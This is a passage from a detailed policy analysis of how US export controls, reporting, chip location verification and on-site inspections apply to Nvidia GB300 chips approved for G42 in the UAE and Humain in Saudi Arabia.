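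There is reasonably good evidence that the RTE exists, because G42 described it publicly over a long period and would risk its licenses if BIS found the description false. There is less evidence that it works as described, or that BIS has made it a license condition.

### What is known about Humain

Humain's public pledge not to buy Huawei equipment also affects who might need access to its data centers, because companies that supply network equipment often maintain it too. A Huawei technician might need to enter the building, and Huawei's support staff might need a login. Buying nothing from Huawei would remove those reasons for access, along with the risk of a backdoor in Huawei's products.

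Humain's pledge about Huawei does not restrict who may rent the chips. Humain could run its data centers entirely on American equipment and still rent them to a Chinese AI company. The pledge also leaves Humain free to buy cameras or cooling controls from another Chinese manufacturer, whereas Semafor reports that G42 used only hardware from Western countries.

Coverage of the approvals does not describe a Humain program comparable to the RTE. There is no public account of how Humain screens its staff and visitors, restricts administrators, or investigates its customers. This is only weak evidence that its controls are weaker than G42's. G42 had more reason to advertise its security, because it spent much of 2025 trying to persuade Washington to approve chip sales and had to overcome concerns about its history in China. Humain could have given BIS an equally detailed plan without naming or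 publicizing it.

BIS had less experience with Humain than with G42. G42 had already held licenses for Nvidia chips, so officials could look at how it had handled the chips. Humain was new, so they had to either judge its plans or require it to have controls in place before the first shipment. Either would be sensible, and Commerce has not said which it chose.

Humain's partners could change who runs the controls. If xAI were the only customer in the large data center the two companies plan, Humain would have one American tenant to check instead of hundreds of small ones. If Amazon ran the machines in the planned AI Zone in Riyadh, it might use its own administrators and customer checks, and BIS would be in a similar position to the one it had with Microsoft in 2024. But the 35,000 chips could equally go to a data center that Humain runs and rents out itself.

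Customer checks will matter more if Humain serves customers far beyond Saudi Arabia, as the Saudi government hopes. A cloud company with customers in dozens of countries has to examine corporate records that vary widely in quality, and some of those customers will have Chinese owners or clients.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A year after the approvals, BIS restricted cloud access directly by adding section 744.24 to the EAR, effective November 19, 2026. The section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. It applies to data centers worldwide, including those of G42 and Humain.

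The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

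The rule covers cloud customers that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS already used this test for physical shipments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the shipment test predates the AI Diffusion Rule. Before November 2026, a Beijing company therefore needed a license to receive GB300s at its own data center in Riyadh, but could rent the same chips from a Saudi operator without one.

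A nationality rule would give different results. A Dubai subsidiary of a Beijing company counts even if all its employees are Emirati, but a company that Chinese citizens founded and headquartered in Dubai, with no parent elsewhere, does not appear to count. G42's reported ban on Chinese workers would not help identify either company.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking who G42's customers are. BIS expects data centers and exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership or control by anyone in the countries concerned.

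The rule also covers indirect access, including computing power rented through an intermediary. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and is told a convincing lie may not have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement, so the drug company in Dubai would remain a problem.

The license requirement in section 744.24 applies only above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Below that level, the section does not require a license even if the customer is openly Chinese.

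An operator can't necessarily avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether those sites count as one, and whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. This could matter in Abu Dhabi, where the planned 5-gigawatt cluster would put many data centers close together. Sites that are far apart could also count as linked, because they can be connected digitally.

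If a data center has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive but acquires some later, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a license, even if that party took no part in the original sale. This is a significant addition for G42 and Humain, because they would normally learn their license conditions from their supplier, but section 744.24 puts this duty on them directly.

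**Existing customers.** A data center that was already supplying more than the threshold to such companies had 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it keeps supplying them without one, it may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that plans to keep buying chips for years. Neither G42 nor Humain has publicly reported having such customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of older arrangements "contestable", so affected operators may challenge them.

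Under the rule, BIS will consider license applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, which BIS says do not pose the same threat to national security. The chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need a way to check what the customer is running.

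Since July 2026, the UAE companies on the approved-entity list have been able to receive chips without an individual license, but BIS's summary of section 744.24 mentions no exemption for them. That section concerns who may use the chips after delivery, which is a separate question from who may receive them.

### How many GB300s reach the threshold

NVIDIA lists the speed of a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs as 1,080 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second) for calculations with 4-bit numbers. That is 15 petaFLOPS per GPU, which matches the figure for a single GPU on NVIDIA's developer site.

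TPP multiplies this speed, counted in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. For one GPU:

15,000 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 60,000 TPP

The threshold divided by this figure gives the number of GPUs:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GPUs

The threshold equals 200 GPUs, slightly less than three full racks. If the approvals count each GPU as one GB300, that is 0.57 percent of a company's 35,000 GPUs. If they count each two-GPU superchip as one GB300, the company has 70,000 GPUs and the share is 0.29 percent.

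The result depends on the number format. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the closely related B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed. At 8 bits, a GPU would therefore run at 5 petaFLOPS, which gives 40,000 TPP.

| Calculation | TPP per GPU | GPUs at the threshold | Share of 35,000 GPUs | Share of 70,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
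| 4-bit numbers | 60,000 | 200 | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| 8-bit numbers | 40,000 | 300 | 0.86% | 0.43% |

The first row matters for compliance, because the EAR use the format that gives a chip its highest TPP. The second row is more informative about training. Most AI training probably did not yet use 4-bit calculations when the Institute for Progress published its report in December 2025, so the 4-bit figure overstated how useful the chips were for training. As more developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, 200 GPUs will become more valuable to a customer even though their TPP stays the same.

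The limit is low compared with the allotments on either calculation. All 35,000 GPUs would have 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the limit. Reuters' valuation implies a rough price of $28,600 per GPU, so 200 of them would cost about $5.7 million. G42 or Humain could therefore exceed the limit by renting a very small part of its capacity to one Chinese company.

A limit this low is also difficult to monitor from a data center's total activity. If 200 of 35,000 GPUs went to a different customer, total power use would barely change. The operator would have to know how many GPUs each customer was using and who owned each customer, then add up the use by all the companies that met the headquarters test. The rule uses the plural "companies", which suggests that their use counts together, but Morrison Foerster says the industry should submit comments on how to aggregate it.

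The licenses for G42 and Humain could be stricter or more lenient than section 744.24, a rule that did not yet exist in November 2025. BIS might have barred every Chinese customer, even one that wanted a single GPU, or it might have allowed a larger amount than the rule does. BIS's 2024 data center program provided for both kinds of conditions.

Some suppliers have reportedly adopted a limit of zero themselves. Two people told CNBC that sellers of Nvidia chips would not supply neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) if any of the capacity was for Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own policy had been to refuse customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. The article does not mention G42 or Humain, but a supplier that applied the same policy to them would be enforcing a stricter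 limit than the public rule. It would also be easier to apply, because a seller can more easily ask for a promise to have no Chinese customers than find out whether those customers are using more than 200 GPUs.

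## Reporting duties and electronic tracking of the chips

The Commerce Department has announced that G42 and Humain have reporting duties but has given no details. BIS depends on information from others because its officials in Washington can't see who logs in to a data center in Abu Dhabi or whether its racks are full.

### What a useful report would contain

A useful report identifies individual chips and gives dates, places and names that BIS can compare with other records. If G42 only wrote to BIS twice a year that all its chips were in place and in proper use, BIS would have nothing to check.

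*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The 2024 data center program required them, along with reports every six months. The table lists six items that BIS would want from G42 or Humain, and the closest published text for each.

| Item | What BIS could check with it | Closest published text |
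|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Whether the chips on site are the ones the exporter shipped | Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for inspections |
| Location | Whether each chip is at an authorized site | 2024 program: application, by site |
| Installation and removal | When a chip arrived, and where it went if it left | 2024 program: inventory logs |
| Customers | Whether a barred company is renting the chips | 2024 program: application |
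| Compute use | Whether actual use fits the declared purpose | 2024 program: estimate in the application |
| Incidents | Whether a theft or break-in has exposed the chips | 2024 program: security plan in the application |

None of these items is documented for the November 2025 licenses. Even the 2024 program may not have required regular updates on all of them, since it asked for customer lists and estimates of computing use when a company applied.

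Removals need particular care because operators also remove chips for legitimate reasons, such as failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 older Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an operator with 35,000 GPUs would replace about 158 a year, worth roughly $4.5 million at the price implied by Reuters' valuation. The study covered only about five replacements a year, so GB300s could fail much more or less often. A dishonest operator could report working chips as broken and sell them. To catch this, BIS would need to know where each "failed" chip went and whether the supplier received it.

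Incident reports need a shorter deadline than other reports, because BIS can do little about the theft of an administrator's password in January if it doesn't learn of it until June.

### One report, from the data center to BIS

Suppose BIS gave G42 reporting terms like those of the 2024 program, and a server maker ships G42 a rack of 72 GPUs from the United States. Before the rack leaves, the exporter files the shipment's details through the Automated Export System, a US government database that BIS can read but the public can't. The airline issues an air waybill describing the cargo. In Abu Dhabi, G42's warehouse staff sign for the rack and record the serial numbers, and its engineers note where they install it.

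Three months later one GPU fails. G42 returns it to the supplier and records the serial numbers of the failed chip and its replacement. At the end of the six months, G42's compliance staff compile the inventory and send it to BIS, either directly or through the exporter that holds the license.

A BIS analyst could then compare the inventory with:

- the license, for the permitted parties and quantity
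- the export filing, for what left the United States
- the air waybill and warehouse records, for what arrived
- the supplier's records, for the chip that failed.

If G42 listed only 70 GPUs, the analyst would ask about the other two. If the rack had come from a factory outside the United States, the analyst might have no US export filing to compare with G42's list. This is probably one reason the 2024 program also required reports from companies that reexported goods to a data center.

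The comparison is much weaker after delivery. License applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is in the building now, as Avellar and Grunewald note. If G42's staff sold eight GPUs and left their serial numbers in the inventory, the documents would still match. Companies can also forge documents. The paper rates document checks as low in effectiveness, useful mainly against evaders of low to moderate sophistication, and says it is unclear how systematically BIS carries them out.

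Customers are harder to check than hardware, because renting a chip over the network creates no air waybill or customs record. BIS could check the customers G42 named against company registers or intelligence files, but it would have no independent list to use to find customers G42 had left out.

Reporting every six months also delays detection. If a chip leaves the day after one report, its absence may not show up in an inventory until the next. Electronic tracking could shorten that delay to a day or less.

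### How a chip's location can be checked

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it was not yet possible to determine where an exported chip was or who owned it. The most developed method for locating a chip uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret cryptographic key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

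The random number prevents someone from replaying an old answer, and the signature prevents a different chip from answering, provided that nobody has copied the key. The delay limits the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has had time to go out and come back, so:

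maximum distance = 4 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2 = 400 km

The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers away, because a reply over fiber would take at least 60 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the round trip would still take 40 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 400 kilometers, because network equipment and the chip's signing account for part of the delay.

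A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply is much less informative. A 60-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one next door to the landmark on a congested network, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

Each landmark defines a circle in which the chip must lie, so using several narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method, but treats network measurements as a complement to other checks because they are insufficient alone.

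The location estimate is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites secondhand. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles (32 kilometers) and back in only 0.32 milliseconds, so a small unexplained delay in a router can shift the estimate by 20 miles.

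This is accurate enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from China but not to tell neighboring buildings apart. If someone moved chips from G42's data center to another company's on the same campus, the replies would look the same. The 2024 program allowed transfers within a country only to another authorized site of the same company, so BIS might treat such a move as a violation even though the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi.

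Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat. An operator could send traffic along a roundabout route to blur the location. If the estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds, the operator could also make a distant chip seem closer by using unusually fast private fiber. The physical limit on signal speed still applies, so this is more useful for hiding a move of a few hundred kilometers than a move to Shenzhen. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements themselves.

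Despite these weaknesses, Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, the same rating they give on-site inspections, which they call costly. They consider location checks relatively cheap, at under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The two Gulf allotments together are worth around $2 billion.

The method works only while a chip is installed and online, so a chip stolen from a warehouse or still in its box sends no response. BIS would need a list of delivered chips to know which ones should be responding, so electronic tracking still depends on the serial numbers in ordinary reports.

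Above all, location data can't identify the person using the chip. If a company in Hangzhou rents a GB300 in Abu Dhabi, the chip still responds from Abu Dhabi with the correct signature and delay.

### What Nvidia has offered

Nvidia moved from a voluntary monitoring tool to a required one in about a year. In December 2025, it announced that it was developing optional software for data center operators to monitor their GPUs. It stressed that the GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches, and the announcement was mainly about saving energy and finding faulty parts.

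According to TechInformed's account of a Reuters story, the software would also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed this, and that Reuters described the estimates as roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026, free of charge. Nvidia says a small program on each server sends data on power, temperature, use and errors to the company's cloud service. The program is read-only, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip that had been moved.

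Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The chip produces signed measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia service checks them daily or on demand. The GB300 is a Blackwell product, so G42 and Humain could use this function. Attestation would give BIS better evidence of a chip's identity than a serial number on a sticker, which a smuggler can move to something else.

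But a chip appears on the dashboard only if the operator enrolls it. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, once the operator has installed the program, the dashboard displays the machines whose GPUs are enrolled. If G42 received 72 GPUs and enrolled 64, the dashboard would show 64 healthy GPUs. BIS would notice the other eight only by comparing the dashboard with the delivery records.

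On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The requirement is part of a wider compliance program. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, calls the program a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. In March 2026, the chip industry's US trade association called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

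G42 and Humain both plan to rent computing power to others, so they probably count as non-US neoclouds, but Nvidia has not named them. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia also has not given a start date, listed the chip models or explained what happens to an operator that refuses. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs worldwide, while Humain alone has said it will acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips. If either company used part of its allotment on chips from AMD or Cerebras, Nvidia's tool would not track those chips.

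Nvidia describes the tool as support for audits. It has not announced that BIS will receive a continuous feed, so BIS may see the data only when it asks. Measurements of chip use could help BIS see how busy the machines were. But Nvidia says the tool collects only data about the machines, so BIS would still have to match that activity to customers.

### G42's common operating picture

In February 2026, G42 proposed the common operating picture (COP), a system for monitoring US-made AI chips. The COP would run within the RTE, G42's existing set of security controls. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) presents the plan as an attempt to ease Washington's concerns about China.

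According to G42's announcement, the COP would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and provide continuous information about their deployment and authorized use. It would also include safeguards that follow US export controls and create "structured engagement channels" with regulators. G42 also plans to use cryptographic methods, including what it calls "token-level tracking", to track the use of computing power across its clusters.

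G42 does not define "token". In AI, a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so G42 may mean that it would count how much work its models do for each customer. BIS could use that count to measure each customer's usage. In computer security, a token is a digital credential, so G42 may instead mean that each job would carry proof of the account that submitted it, which would let BIS trace jobs to accounts.

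Either version could make it hard for a corrupt administrator to delete or alter records, if that person had no access to the keys, but would not establish who owns the customer. If a shell company resold its computing time to a Chinese lab, the system could produce an accurate cryptographic record of the shell company's use without revealing the lab's involvement.

G42 announced an "intent to develop and implement" the framework and gave no date for completion. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, an AI-assisted article, describes the COP as a replacement for relying on periodic audits. G42 promised only to "modernize traditional compliance constructs" over time, which it could do while keeping audits and six-month reports.

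The State Department was more cautious still. In a statement emailed on April 6, 2026, about a March 26 meeting of US and UAE officials, it called the RTE "already operational" but said that G42 and its US partners "are exploring" a COP as an additional mechanism, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

The same statement, as quoted in The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*, refers to G42's efforts to improve the RTE in line with "jointly agreed security and governance requirements". This is a clue to the secret conditions, since the two governments had apparently settled on some requirements for G42 by then. The State Department did not list them or connect them to the November licenses.

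In an earlier statement on the chip approval, Presight, a company in the G42 group, wrote that the licensing "builds on a common operating picture" developed by the United States and the UAE. Here the phrase seems to mean a shared understanding between the governments. The statement is poor evidence that a monitoring system existed when Commerce approved the chips, since G42 announced its intention to develop one only in February.

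No one appears to have publicly announced between April and early December 2026 that the COP had begun operating. G42 may have built parts of it privately, and Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence would have made the location checks easier. But without a launch date, a test result or a regulator's confirmation, the COP can't count as an existing safeguard.

### Helberg's "total transparency"

Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan as "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He testified that G42 had agreed to build a system that "could allow American policymakers to have total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using its UAE clusters in breach of US export rules, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a repost of a news report.

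Helberg said "could", so he was describing a system that did not yet exist. But he described a firmer commitment than G42 or the State Department did. He said that G42 had "agreed to build" the COP, while G42 announced that it intended to, and the State Department, after a March meeting that Helberg co-chaired, wrote of exploring the idea.

G42's description doesn't support "total transparency" either. US officials would have that only if they saw the data themselves or received it in a form that G42 could not edit. G42 promises "continuous transparency" without specifying for whom, and its "structured engagement channels" with regulators could mean a live feed to BIS, a quarterly meeting or a telephone number. With a live feed, BIS could notice that 500 GPUs had stopped reporting overnight, while at a quarterly meeting it would hear G42's explanation weeks later.

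The UAE may resist the more open versions. The National reports that at the March meeting UAE officials stressed "preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". A live feed of a state-linked company's computing use would also reveal a good deal about its customers, some of which may be UAE government agencies.

Helberg was also speaking of the clusters that G42 uses and owns. A Microsoft-owned cluster in Abu Dhabi might fall outside the system, even though a Chinese customer could misuse it in the same way.

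If G42 built everything it described and gave BIS direct access, the COP would be much better than a report every six months. BIS could quickly learn that chips had moved or gone offline and could trace computing use to particular accounts. It would still have to investigate who was behind those accounts. Helberg emphasized assurance on this point, but it is the part G42's plan explains least.

### Humain's position

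Humain does not appear to have announced an equivalent of the COP, although it could have agreed to similar monitoring in its confidential license terms. It had apparently received chips by late February 2026. A headline accompanying MEXC's repost reads "Humain receives first shipment of fast Nvidia AI chips". If the chips came under the November license, any reporting duties that start on arrival had already begun.

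G42 has offered its framework as a model for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and critical minerals. The UAE joined in January 2026. MEXC's incomplete list of members includes the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia. Humain might therefore have no obligation to follow G42's model even if the group adopted it.

Nvidia's requirement could apply to Humain sooner. If Nvidia treats Humain as a neocloud, Humain will have to install Fleet Intelligence whether or not it designs its own system, and some data about its chips will pass through an American company's servers. That would help BIS find missing hardware in Saudi Arabia, but BIS would still depend on Humain to identify its customers.

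## Inspection: visiting the sites and counting the chips

No public source reports that the November 2025 licenses give US officials a right to inspect G42's or Humain's data centers. The Commerce Department promised to monitor compliance, but BIS could do that by reading the companies' reports, without visiting the sites. BIS has required access before, in its 2024 data center program, which made applicants agree to on-site reviews.

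BIS can ask to visit the sites even if the licenses don't mention inspections. It ordinarily does this through an end-use check, a visit to a foreign company that has received, or wants to receive, goods under US export controls. An inspection clause would mainly change the consequences of a refusal. If G42 had agreed to one, turning an officer away would breach the license. Without one, BIS could still count the refusal against G42, but might need another ground for calling it a violation.

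### How an end-use check works

In a pre-license check, BIS finds out whether the buyer is a genuine and reliable business before deciding on the application. In a post-shipment verification, it confirms that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them lawfully. According to BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, post-shipment verification also covers goods that need no individual license. BIS can therefore check chips that G42 receives under the July 2026 rule as well as those it bought under its November license. None of BIS, G42 and Humain appears to have announced either kind of check.

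The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, gives the fullest description of the procedure. A specialist in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis searches export filings, license records and intelligence reports for a shipment or company to check, and submits the choice for approval. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS agent stationed at a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. BIS can send agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers.

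Before the visit, the specialist tries to obtain papers from the exporter, such as the export filing, an air waybill or invoice, a description of the product, and a copy of the license "including all conditions". An officer visiting G42 could therefore compare the unpublished terms and the shipping papers with what is in the building. But BIS does not require specialists to obtain these papers, so an officer might arrive without them.

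The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision:

- **Favorable:** the company is using the goods in full compliance with the license and the regulations.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not finish the check, for example because the company did not cooperate or the officer could not get into the building.

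After an unfavorable check, the specialist must put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead, which can become a civil or criminal case. BIS then looks more closely at any license application that names a party on the watch list. After an unverified check, the parties also go on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate them for the public Unverified List.

The watch list is now a bigger threat to Humain than to G42. Humain still needs a license for each new batch of chips, while G42 has been able to receive chips without one since July 2026, so BIS has fewer G42 applications to delay.

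**Consent.** US law authorizes BIS to make these checks, but its officers have no police powers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. They arrange visits through the US embassy and the host government, and they need the company to let them in. BIS told the auditors that the number of checks it can make depends partly on the access its officers get. If either government objected to a visit, BIS would probably rate the check unverified and would not know whether the chips were there.

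Both governments have a strong reason to agree to inspections because they want more chips. The UAE has also worked with BIS for years, and the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register cites that cooperation as a reason for treating the country more favorably. Still, the director of a data center that serves government agencies may show an officer the racks but not the customer records.

### How well the checks have worked

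The auditors found 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favorable. It rated 38, or 5.6 percent, unfavorable because they found signs of a violation, and 94 unverified because the officer could not reach a conclusion. In its reply, BIS cited the almost 20 percent that were not favorable as evidence that the checks work, but that figure includes the 94 unverified checks.

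BIS was also slow to act on bad results. Its specialists opened no lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. They left 15 parties from unverified checks off the watch list and took 706 days to add another. Of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. For seven of these, staff could not find any documents, including the officer's trip report.

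These findings apply only partly to G42 and Humain. Most of the companies in the audit were probably far less prominent, and a supervisor is unlikely to forget a failed check at a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. BIS's trouble in picking targets from millions of shipping records also matters less when it already knows which two companies have the chips. Poor records would still matter a great deal, because an officer who counts chips in 2027 needs to know which serial numbers a colleague saw in 2026, and where.

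The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also asked BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that officers would rush their visits to meet a target. It therefore has no public standard for how often an officer should visit a site with a billion dollars' worth of chips.

### Officers, posts and budget

The officer responsible for the UAE works at the US consulate in Dubai. BIS's *ECO* page for that post also lists Saudi Arabia and 13 other countries. The same office would therefore normally check both G42 and Humain, although its staff would have to travel abroad to see Humain's chips. BIS's undated description of the program lists one officer in Dubai and two each in Beijing and Frankfurt. The July 2026 rule confirms that BIS keeps an "Export Control Officer presence" in the UAE but doesn't state how many officers are there.

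Data centers are a small part of that office's work. The International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* describes a thriving reexport trade through Dubai and the northern emirates, so the officer has many ordinary shipments to monitor. Officers also advise companies and deal with local governments.

BIS completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). At the time of the request, BIS had 12 officers overseas, which it called "far too few". If they had made all the checks, each would have made about 120 a year, or roughly one every two working days. The true average is somewhat lower because agents from the United States made some of the checks. At that pace, an officer can visit a trading company and look at a few crates, but can rarely spend a week in a data center.

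BIS has since received more money and asked for much more. In February 2026, Representative Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 officers were conducting checks overseas. In July, Kessler told a House committee that BIS wanted to increase its enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The 25 probably include posts that Congress had funded but BIS had not yet filled, since the number had doubled within months. The table combines Kessler's figures with those in the earlier budget request and the totals that Mondaq, a legal news site, reports for the last two years.

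| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officers overseas | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

Kessler testified that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Peters (2026), who heads its enforcement unit, had said nearly the same in February in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. The workload figures support them, although officials asking for money have a reason to stress how little they have. By BIS's count, its agents in the United States carry an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work.

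In Congress, Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) proposed a legal minimum of 30 officers at overseas posts for five years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) had already approved her separate bill to increase the number of these officers.

BIS could visit two companies several times a year with its current staff if it made them a priority, though more officers would help. Expertise may be harder to find. BIS describes its officers as having law enforcement, commercial and diplomatic skills, but someone checking who uses a GPU cluster also needs to understand job logs and cloud accounts. The 2027 request includes 38 engineers, but according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, they would work on license determinations and testify in criminal cases.

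### The argument that racks are easy to count

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that officials had exaggerated the danger of chip smuggling. He told an Amazon Web Services conference in June that people talked as if the chips could leave in a briefcase, but they come in "server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons." He said it was "very easy to basically verify" that they were in the right place (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, Reuters). A month later he compared the systems to mainframe computers and said that the Gulf states would honor their security agreement with the United States (The National, 2025).

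The arithmetic supports him on counting. If each "GB300" in the approvals is one GPU, a company's full allotment fills about 486 standard racks, weighing nearly 1,000 tons at two tons each. An officer who spent one minute on each rack would finish in about eight hours. If each "GB300" is a two-GPU superchip, the count would take two working days. Few other controlled goods worth a billion dollars would be so easy to find, and a missing rack would leave a gap that is hard to explain.

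His claim that the equipment is hard to smuggle is weaker. Kessler testified that BIS agents had helped indict three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. An indictment is only an accusation, but the case suggests smugglers can move bulky servers if they have freight companies and plausible paperwork. The Gulf sales are safer in one respect, since BIS knows who is supposed to have the chips and can visit to check.

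An officer who counted 486 racks would also have to identify the chips inside to find out whether each rack still held its 72 GPUs. GPUs are much easier to carry than a two-ton rack, and Peters told Congress about indictments in Texas and Florida over the smuggling of AI chips and GPUs.

### How many chips an inspector would have to check

One officer would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to identify all 35,000 GPUs at one minute each. One minute is optimistic, because reading a serial number by eye may mean switching off a server and sliding it out of the rack, which interrupts a customer's work.

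The officer can check a random sample instead. Suppose 1 percent of the 35,000 GPUs, or 350, are missing. A randomly chosen serial number then has a 99 percent chance of belonging to a chip that is present. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all present is approximately:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent

The check would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The exact figure is slightly higher, 95.2 percent, because the officer would not check the same chip twice.

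The method is much worse at finding small losses. If 0.1 percent of the chips are missing, the same calculation with 0.999 gives a 74 percent chance that all 300 are present, so the officer would find a gap only 26 percent of the time. The table gives the results for four sizes of loss, valued at the $28,600 per GPU implied by Reuters' estimate.

| GPUs missing | Share of 35,000 | Rough value | Chance that a check of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
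|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1% | $10 million | 95% | about 300 |
| 72 (as many as one rack holds) | 0.2% | $2.1 million | 46% | about 1,425 |
| 35 | 0.1% | $1 million | 26% | about 2,870 |
| 1 | 0.003% | $28,600 | 0.9% | 33,250 |

The sample size depends mostly on the share of chips that are missing and very little on the total. If the approvals covered 70,000 GPUs, an officer would still need to check only about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1 percent were missing. This helps because nobody outside the deal knows which total is right.

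The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The officer has a complete list of the delivered chips from a source other than the company, such as the exporter.
- The choice is random, and the company does not know it in advance.
- The officer can reach every chip on the list, at every site.
- The officer always recognizes a missing or substituted chip.

Real checks would often fall short of these. BIS normally gives notice of a visit, and an officer who may enter only one of three buildings learns nothing about the other two. The chips also have to be sampled individually. In Nvidia's standard rack, the GPUs sit in trays of four, so an officer could save time by opening 75 trays and checking all 300 GPUs in them. But if someone had removed the missing chips in whole trays, the 300 results would count as only 75 independent checks, and the chance of detecting a 1 percent loss would fall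 from 95 to 53 percent.

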